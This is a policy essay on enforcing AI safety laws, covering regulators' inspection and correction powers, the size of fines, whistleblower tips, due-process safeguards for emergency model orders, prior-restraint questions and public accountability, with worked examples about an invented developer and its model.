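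Her point about other tools identifies a weakness in the July bill. A developer would have to tell its IVO how it planned to respond to each report, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to do so. But the penalty clause doesn't cover a developer that responds on time and then leaves the problem unfixed. The IVO would say the response was inadequate and the Under Secretary would learn of it, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish that opinion. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up because the regulator could punish them, and honest audits of AI developers will also need the backing of a regulator with that power.

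Private auditors also can't do all of the government's testing. Some could eventually get the security clearances that Josh Gottheimer says they lack, but officials would still want to run the most sensitive weapons tests themselves. The agency would need its own testers for the back-checks anyway, so the same small team could run those weapons tests too.

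## Inspecting developers, ordering corrections and setting penalties

A regulator that backs up auditors' findings must also be able to check the facts itself when an auditor's report seems too lenient or an employee sends a tip.

Suppose an engineer tells an AI agency that Pellworth, the invented developer, released its Heron model without running all the tests in its safety plan. The agency can start by asking for the test logs. This takes little effort, but Pellworth chooses what to send, and some logs may not exist. The agency can fill such gaps by interviewing staff, preferably without a manager in the room.

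In an inspection, officials see the company's original records on its own servers. Inspections work best without notice, as the French breast implant fraud showed. Officials can also test the company's model themselves, so they can learn about it even when the paperwork is missing. If they find a problem, they can order the company to correct it by a certain date, and fine the company if it doesn't.

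### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's powers in an *enforcement pyramid*. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, and most cases end there. The higher levels are, in order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a license and its permanent loss. The regulator moves up if the company refuses to cooperate and back down once it cooperates.

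The lower levels of enforcement work because the regulator can move to the higher ones. Pellworth will take a warning letter seriously if it expects a fine to follow. But if the regulator can only write letters or close the company, it will rarely go beyond a letter over a missing test. Closing Pellworth would harm customers and staff far more than the offense justifies, and courts and politicians would object. Pellworth's managers know this, so they can ignore the letters.

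In June 2026, no federal AI law let the Commerce Department order a developer to repair a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards of its Fable 5 model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Because the department couldn't order a repair, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. An order to fix the safeguards within two weeks would have been much less disruptive, though the flaw would have remained in the meantime.

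The enforcement pyramid suits companies that deal with the regulator repeatedly over ordinary faults. It's a poor guide when a first failure could kill thousands of people, so officials must be able to go straight to its most severe sanctions in an emergency.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act has the most complete set of escalating enforcement powers of the laws compared here. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer of a general-purpose model is following the rules. The Commission can hold an informal "structured dialogue" with the developer first.

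Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The office can bring in independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding.

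Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines cover sending misleading information and refusing access to a model, as well as breaking the main rules. Otherwise, a company that had broken the main rules might pay less by obstructing an investigation than by cooperating with it.

Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act don't mention interviewing staff or visiting a laboratory. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, lets the Commission do both.

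The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026, and much of its known work is preparation. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a channel for anonymous tips. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone under Article 101, and a fine this early would be unusual. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later.

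### American laws and bills

| Power | EU AI Act (in force) | RAISE Act (starts January 1, 2027) | FRONTIER Act, July text (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for documents | Yes | Only the reports that the Act or a rule requires | Mostly required reports and audits |
| Interview staff | Not in Articles 91 to 93 | No | Auditors only |
| Inspect | Not in Articles 91 to 93 | No | Auditors only |
| Test a model | Yes | No | Through auditors |
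| Order a correction | Yes | No | A court can, if the attorney general sues |
| Fine | The Commission | The attorney general, through a court; the office for disclosure statements | Federal or state attorneys general, through a court |

New York's office has relatively weak enforcement powers. The New York State Legislature's text gives it no right to enter a laboratory or test a model. Under a separate, general state law, the attorney general can subpoena a company suspected of repeated illegal conduct.

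The July version of the FRONTIER Act leaves most of the investigating to auditors and gives the Under Secretary for AI Security no subpoena power. If the Under Secretary suspected that an auditor had missed something, they could order another assessment but couldn't send an inspector.

Under the bill, the federal attorney general could sue for a fine and for an injunction ordering compliance, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive incident reports. The states' power to sue would help if the federal government chose to ignore a violation. But under the July bill text, a federal lawsuit would block or pause a state's lawsuit over the same violation. A federal attorney general who wanted to protect a company could therefore sue first and settle for very little.

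Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would add corrective orders, an option between a lawsuit and an emergency order. They will be useful only if they are specific. For example, Heron's filter stopped 88 of 100 harmful requests after its May update, down from 96. An order could give Pellworth 20 working days to get the filter back to 96%, measured on 1,000 requests the company hasn't seen, and require it to switch off the new browser until then. If Pellworth missed the deadline, a daily fine would begin without another investigation.

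The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still asking experts for advice on its text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. One sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy, said the bill would bring in outsiders to check companies' work. The sponsors should also include enforcement steps between the bill's civil penalties and its emergency power.

The AI Kill Switch Act mostly covers the most severe enforcement measures. Before ordering a shutdown, Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A company that disobeyed the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The department could also fine a company up to $2 million a day for not having a working kill switch, Roll Call reports, so it could act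 before an emergency. The rules should require regular shutdown drills with an inspector present, because nobody can know whether a switch works without trying it.

### The Davis-Besse reactor

A regulator with strong powers may not use them. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant and could order any plant to shut down. Engineers had recently found cracks in the metal nozzles on top of some reactors, and in August the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refueling stop planned for spring. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, then agreed to let the plant run until February 16, 2002.

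In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

That December, the NRC's inspector general reported that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The inspector general also found that the agency seemed to have informally required "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would close a plant, when the proper test was whether officials still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the findings and defended the staff's decision.

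FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections. The agency fined it $5.45 million in 2005, and the next year the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The shutdown it had tried to postpone kept the plant closed for two years and cost the company around $600 million, far more than the penalties.

NRC staff had the authority to act but lacked certainty, and AI officials will face the same difficulty because they can rarely prove that a model will cause harm. A law should therefore specify how much evidence officials need for each step. A credible tip could be enough to request documents, and a failed test could be enough to order a correction. If a developer refuses or postpones a safety test, officials should be able to limit the model's use until they have the result, without first proving that the model is dangerous. The emergency procedure for stopping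 a model needs its own safeguards.

### How large the fines are

The table applies each maximum penalty to a developer with $60 billion in yearly revenue (about $164 million a day) and to Pellworth, which earns $800 million a year (about $2.2 million a day). This is meant to show the size of the penalties, and some of these rules might not cover Pellworth.

| Maximum daily fine | Share of the larger company's daily revenue | Share of Pellworth's daily revenue |
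|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, most violations: $1 million | 0.6% | 46% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, no working switch: $2 million | 1.2% | 91% |
| FRONTIER Act, breaking an emergency order: $10 million | 6% | 456% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, disobeying a shutdown order: $20 million | 12% | 913% |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the FRONTIER Act's penalty limits apply to each violation, so a developer that broke several rules could owe more than the limit for one. Deliberately breaking an emergency order would also be a crime.

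The EU's 3% ceiling would cap fines at $1.8 billion for the larger company, or 11 days of revenue, and at $24 million for Pellworth. A single violation of the FRONTIER Act, at $1 million a day, would have to last almost five years to cost the larger company as much.

New York's law is weaker still because it fines companies per violation, not per day. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which the larger company earns in about nine minutes. A bill called RAISE Act 2.0 would raise the maximum to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could then cost $90 million, still under 2% of what the larger company would earn in that time. The bill would also require a senior officer to certify the company's filings, which might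 worry executives more than the fine.

Relative to revenue, a flat fine is 75 times larger for Pellworth than for the larger company. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting the daily fine as a percentage of revenue too. The Digital Services Act allows up to 5% of average daily revenue for each day a company keeps disobeying certain orders, which would be about $8.2 million a day for the larger company and $110,000 for Pellworth. The AI Act has no daily penalty like this for general-purpose models. The procedure Congress chooses would determine whether a federal agency could impose these fines without a jury.

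### The chance of getting caught

Fines, like damages, deter less when a company may never have to pay. If it cares only about money, breaking a rule is worthwhile when

g > p × F

where g is what it gains, p is the chance that it has to pay and F is the fine.

Suppose the larger company skips a month of required tests and releases a model 30 days early, which brings in an extra $8 million a day, or $240 million. Officials have a 20% chance of finding out and winning the case. If the FRONTIER Act's fine covered those 30 days, it would be $30 million, so the expected fine would be $6 million. Even if the company were certain to pay the full fine, it would still gain $210 million.

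The number of days is open to argument because the bill counts every day on which a violation continues. A court might decide that the violation lasted until the company ran the missing tests. If that took a year, the fine could reach $365 million, but the expected fine would be $73 million and skipping the tests would still be profitable.

If a developer had a 20% chance of having to pay, the fine would need to be more than $1.2 billion ($240 million ÷ 0.2) to remove the profit. The EU's maximum is large enough, with an expected fine of $360 million, but it would be too small if the chance fell below about 13%. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum.

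Companies have other reasons to obey, such as their reputation and the risk of an injunction, so these figures overstate the temptation to break the rules. But in this formula, doubling the chance of getting caught deters as much as doubling the penalty, so better detection can substitute for bigger fines. A legislature may approve a few more inspectors more readily than a $2 billion fine. Outside audits should also help, though those in Illinois don't begin until 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*.

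### Tips from employees

Employees often know about a violation long before an inspector could find it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In health care, where federal law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41%. The study omits frauds that nobody discovered, and safety violations may be different, but an AI agency with few inspectors would be unwise to ignore reports from employees.

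The July FRONTIER bill mostly does. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. That is slightly too strong, because anyone could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, though a skipped test doesn't count as an incident under the bill. The Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers but could ignore those from the public. The bill also wouldn't stop a company from firing the person who reported it.

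Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) note in *US Federal* that the June discussion draft included whistleblower protections. Anthropic's draft bill has them too, according to Baker Botts, so at least one large developer seems willing to accept them. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

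Protecting whistleblowers from being fired isn't always enough. In 2024 OpenAI had to drop exit agreements that could have cost former employees their vested shares if they criticized the company. A federal law should cancel any contract that stops someone from talking to the regulator. It should also protect contractors and outside evaluators. Common Dreams reported that Dario Amodei wants independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", but a company could take that access away if they reported something awkward.

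Congress could also pay for good tips. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At those rates, the reward from a $1.8 billion fine would be at least $180 million. That might tempt an employee to let a violation grow before reporting it, so an AI program would need a cap and a smaller reward for late reports. Some tips will be mistaken or come from people with a grudge. A tip alone should be enough for officials to request documents, but they should confirm it before ordering a correction or seeking a fine.

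## Giving developers a fair hearing and holding the body to account

Officials who act on a tip or a failed test will sometimes be wrong. They may test the wrong version of a model, trust an employee with a grudge, or target a company because the president dislikes it. Eight safeguards make these errors less likely or easier to undo. Most of the safeguards take time, though, and a dangerous model can cause harm while officials wait.

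### Eight safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Error it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials invent a standard for one company | Months of drafting beforehand, but none during a case |
| Notice | The agency acts on a problem that the developer could have explained or fixed | Days or weeks, if notice comes before the order |
| Access to the file | A faulty test goes unnoticed because the developer never sees it | A few days to remove secrets |
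| Written reasons | Officials act on a hunch, or for a motive they wouldn't admit | Hours for a short order, days for a full decision |
| Hearing | Officials hear only one reading of disputed evidence | Several weeks, though an order can stay in force meanwhile |
| Separate investigator and judge | The person who built the case is reluctant to drop it | A few days for someone new to read the file |
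| Time limits | A temporary order becomes permanent through neglect | None, though a short limit may force a decision before testers finish |
| Court review | The agency exceeds its powers or ignores evidence | Often months, unless the order stays in force during the case |

Suppose officials order Pellworth, the invented developer, to withdraw its Heron model because it gave a tester usable instructions for growing a pathogen. If officials withhold the test log, Pellworth can only repeat that Heron is safe. If Pellworth can see the log, it may notice that the model hash recorded there belongs to an internal version without filters, which the public never had, and its engineers could clear this up in an afternoon.

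Access is harder to arrange when the evidence is classified. Officials can write an unclassified summary, or let a lawyer with a security clearance read the original but not tell the client what it contains. But a lawyer may not recognize a badly designed test, so a cleared engineer should be able to read it too.

A hearing slows the agency down much less if it comes after the order. The Supreme Court has long accepted later hearings in emergencies. In 1908 it let Chicago seize spoiled poultry without a hearing first, and in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) it upheld a law under which a suspended bank official could wait up to 90 days for a decision. But a mistaken order harms the company until the agency corrects it.

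Whether officials should give notice before issuing an order depends on how soon the harm might happen. Pellworth earns about $2.2 million a day. If all of that comes from Heron, a mistaken 45-day order would cost Pellworth about $99 million. If half of such orders were mistaken and a hearing beforehand exposed every mistake, the hearing would save Pellworth about $49 million on average.

Now suppose the hearing takes two weeks and Heron has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. If that risk is spread evenly over a year, waiting for the hearing adds about $38 million of expected harm, and officials should hear Pellworth first. If the whole risk falls within the next 30 days, waiting adds about $467 million, and they should act at once.

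### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order, day by day

The FRONTIER Act, a pending bill, has the most detailed emergency procedure of the American proposals. The table shows the longest path a first order against Pellworth could take under the July text of the bill on Representative Lori Trahan's website.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the order | The Secretary of Commerce gives Pellworth notice and a chance to respond or fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time |
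| 0 | Pellworth receives a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for Pellworth to apply for an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide, if Pellworth applied on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

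Pellworth can shorten this by applying early, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If Pellworth applies on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31 and the order lapses by day 38, unless a final order replaces it. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The Secretary also picks the hearing officer and could choose someone who helped prepare the order. Congress could fix this by requiring a judge from outside the department.

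The developer is entitled to all the information the Secretary relied on. That is generous, but the bill has no procedure for classified evidence at the hearing. Officials might leave out their best evidence to avoid disclosing it, so the bill should provide for representatives with security clearance.

Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can review an order, and normally not until the order is final. Pellworth could therefore be unable to sell Heron for 45 days before a judge looked at the case. If the provisional order then lapsed without a final order, the company might never get a ruling on whether the provisional order was lawful. Claims that the emergency power is unconstitutional are an exception. Congress could let the court hear any challenge after two weeks, while leaving the order in force.

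Once a case begins, the judge has ten days to set a schedule but no deadline for deciding. The order stays in effect unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is unlawful or *arbitrary and capricious*, which roughly means that the Secretary ignored important evidence or gave no sensible reason. Either side can appeal within 30 days.

The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only after making a new finding based on the facts at the time. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals and doesn't provide for a new hearing. Pellworth could ask the Secretary to lift the order at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. It could also challenge each renewal in court.

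The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that Congress would receive each order and a report on the use of the power every six months. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so the public might not learn why a model had disappeared for six weeks. A one-page notice on the day of the order would avoid this without revealing the flaw.

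### Articles 94 and 101 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives developers different rights depending on whether the European Commission wants to restrict a model or fine its developer. Article 94 covers restrictions and borrows its rules from a 2019 regulation on product safety. Officials must state the exact grounds for a decision and explain how to appeal. They must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before they act, but in urgent cases they can act first and hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards.

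Article 101 covers fines and has no exception for urgency. The Commission must always send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's answer before fining it, because a punishment can wait. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. When they review an order to withdraw a model, EU judges mostly check whether the Commission acted lawfully and don't choose a different remedy.

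A developer therefore has stronger protection against a fine than against the withdrawal of its product, although a withdrawal could cost it more. The 3% ceiling would limit Pellworth's fine to about 11 days of revenue. Withdrawing Heron for a month would cost Pellworth more than that if Heron brought in most of its income.

Neither article sets an end date for a restriction, so the FRONTIER Act is better in this respect. European courts can also be slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the courts didn't finally cancel the main part of that decision until 2024. A developer can ask a judge to suspend an order during the case, but must show that waiting would cause serious and irreparable damage.

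### What happened in the United States in 2026

American officials restricted two developers' models in June 2026, before Congress had passed any law on stopping a frontier model. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary early reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The three-page order is published in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

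Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter about its Fable and Mythos models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a license before giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off access for everyone.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes both events.

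Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic on June 30, after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). His department reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework for its voluntary reviews but didn't publish it.

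The government had a serious security argument. According to a Reuters account summarized in Kim (2026), *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, Lutnick warned in his letter that Chinese and Russian military intelligence might exploit the models. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and its unwillingness to deal with the flaws in Fable 5. If someone finds a way around the safeguards of a model that is good at hacking, foreign spies could use that method within hours. Explaining the flaw in public would help them, and a private letter takes effect at once.

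Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that other companies' models had similar ones. If so, restricting one company did little for security. Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the government never published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A second agency's engineers could at least have checked whether the flaw was unusual.

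The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Commerce Department regularly uses private letters under that law to restrict sales of chips to particular buyers. It had never used one to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States. On June 18, Rep. Liccardo's office questioned this new use in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued.

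| Safeguard | Controls on Fable and Mythos | Limits on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None for deciding when a model needs a license | None |
| Notice | The official says the government had raised concerns with Anthropic | OpenAI discussed its plans with the government before launch |
| Access to the file | None made public | None made public |
| Written reasons | A private letter | None made public |
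| Hearing | None made public | None made public |
| Separate investigator and judge | The department that imposed the controls also decided when to lift them | No separate decision-maker made public |
| Time limit | None; the controls lasted 18 days | None; approval took 12 days |
| Court review | Very limited | No formal order to challenge |

The 2018 law limited court review by exempting most export control decisions from the usual federal rules on challenging an agency. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but it's hard to win a case like that within 18 days.

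The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a licensing system without a law behind it. The center opposes the administration politically, but it accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main concern is secrecy, which would make it almost impossible to detect if officials favored one party or a friendly company when choosing who gets early access.

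The charge is partly right. Anthropic did need a license, and the 2018 law allowed export licenses, but Congress had hardly imagined using them to cut off Americans' access to a chatbot. OpenAI needed no license and agreed to a request, but it had good reason to comply because it had just seen its main rival lose two products. The executive order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, but that doesn't settle the matter, because officials can still use their powers under other laws.

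The FRONTIER Act tries to close this route. Its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official restricted a model on that ground in any other way. But officials could avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as the foreign espionage cited in Lutnick's letter. A better clause would cover any order that withdraws a model from the American public for security reasons.

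The clause would also do little about informal requests, because a developer that agrees to a delay is unlikely to sue. Congress could require officials to put such requests in writing and publish them within 30 days. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

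### Whether a license is a prior restraint on speech

A law could provide all eight safeguards and still violate the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a government ban on speech before it takes place. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court recognized only a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

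The main case on licensing speech is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, and the U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a censor has to approve a film within a short, fixed period or go to court to stop it. The censor also has to prove that the film isn't protected speech, and the court has to decide promptly.

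If these rules applied to AI models, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would probably fail, because the developer has to sue, usually can't sue until the order is final, and isn't guaranteed a prompt judgment. The American AI Security Act limits the government's review to 60 days, but a developer that rejected the National Security Agency's recommendations would also have to sue. Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to *Freedman*, because the government would have to ask a judge to halt a model.

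The rules may not apply to model licenses, however. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city can require permits for large events in a park without *Freedman*'s safeguards, because the permit doesn't depend on what anyone plans to say. A license that depends only on whether a model can break into computers might also be exempt, but one that depends on the model's political opinions, as China's partly does, almost certainly wouldn't be.

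A court would also have to decide whether releasing a model is speech. Developers often cite *Bernstein v. United States*, which also began with export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a license. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations.

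The decision is a weak precedent. The appeals court withdrew it a few months later to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government then relaxed its rules, so that panel never decided the case. However, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

*Bernstein*'s reasoning also fits model weights badly. A programmer writes source code that other people can read, while training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. The judges limited their ruling to source code and didn't decide whether the machine-readable version of a program is also protected. Their reasoning would protect a paper describing how Pellworth trained Heron, and probably the training code, much better than it would protect Heron's weights.

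Developers can reasonably reply that a digital music file is also a long string of numbers that nobody reads, yet music is fully protected as speech. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them. But people mostly download weights to make a computer do something. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program that unlocked DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban targeted what the program did.

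Whether Heron's answers are protected speech is a separate question, and it arises even if Pellworth keeps the weights private. The arguments for protection are that users have a right to receive information and that Pellworth chooses what Heron will discuss. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida wasn't prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The Supreme Court hasn't decided the issue.

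Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk without waiting for the answer. They can limit licensing to a short list of dangerous abilities, forbid officials to consider a model's opinions, and exempt papers and training methods. They can also require the agency to go to court within perhaps 14 days of blocking a release. Officials would have to spend some time preparing a case, but the public would stay protected because the block would remain until the judge ruled.

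### Accountability to the public

Hearings and lawsuits protect developers, who have lawyers and a reason to complain, but they do much less for the public when an agency is too lenient. People outside the industry need other ways to find out what the agency decides and to object.

The agency should publish how many applications it received, approved, approved with conditions and refused, how long each took, and the results of any appeals. It should also list withdrawn applications, which China's regulator omits, because a developer may withdraw after officials hint at a refusal.

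Statistics alone won't prove favoritism when there are so few developers. If eight developers submit three models each and every review independently has a 25% chance of being delayed, there is about a 12% chance that at least one developer has all three delayed. The agency should therefore also publish a short explanation of each decision, taken from its decision file.

An outside auditor could check whether those explanations are true. The July FRONTIER bill directs the Government Accountability Office to study the market for private auditors, but not the government's own decisions. Congress could have the office review a random sample of closed files each year, including cases where officials received a warning and did nothing.

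Congress could also review emergency orders itself, and the Center for American Progress suggests letting it override them. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), however, Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of one house. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. The statute could instead end an order after, say, two renewals unless Congress approves a third. If Congress did nothing, the developer would get its model back, which could be dangerous if the risk was real.

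Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would give Congress a much larger role. AI companies would need a charter and have to renew it every ten years, and those worth at least $1 billion would need congressional approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Voting on each company would make the decisions public, but it would also give companies a reason to court members of Congress beforehand. Legislators are better placed to set general rules than to judge individual developers.

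An expiry date for the whole law would make Congress revisit it. Five years would probably be long enough for the body to hire staff and collect evidence. But Congress can miss its own deadlines. Lau, Frame and Lennett report that Section 702, a major foreign surveillance law, lapsed on June 12, 2026, after repeated deadlocks. Agencies expected to continue under existing approvals until March 2027. An AI law should have a similar transition, so that safety conditions on models already in use don't end as soon as the law expires.

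Congress should also create a separate body to investigate AI accidents, like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB finds out why a plane crashed but can't license or fine anyone, so it has no earlier approval to defend. It could therefore criticize both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration over the panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in 2024. The Transportation Department has 90 days to respond to the board's recommendations. The board's reports aren't admissible in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies more willing to cooperate.

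After the Hugging Face break-in, the public relied largely on reports from OpenAI and outside researchers. A new House caucus on AI safety plans to help assess the causes of such incidents, Lau and colleagues report, but a caucus can't force a company to hand over records. An AI investigator would need that power and staff who understand the models. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, says that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. The investigator should be able to preserve a model and its logs immediately, before the developer retrains or deletes anything.

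The public may also want to challenge an approval in court. A federal court will hear a case only from someone with *standing*, which requires a concrete injury that the decision caused or is about to cause. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who neither used nor prescribed an abortion pill lacked standing to challenge looser rules for it. Someone who fears that Heron might help start a pandemic would probably lack standing too.

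Congress can't remove this requirement, but it can give a right to sue to people who are more likely to meet it. States are good candidates, because the Supreme Court made it somewhat easier for them to challenge federal inaction in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Rival developers could often show that they would lose sales, but they might sue just to delay a competitor. A 30-day filing limit would help, as would a rule keeping the approval in force unless the judge finds a serious danger.

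The agency can hear objections from anyone, since the rule on standing applies only to federal courts. The law could let any person ask the agency to reopen an approval based on new evidence, and require it to answer in writing within 60 days. A researcher who found a way around Heron's filter in June would then get a reasoned reply by August without hiring a lawyer.
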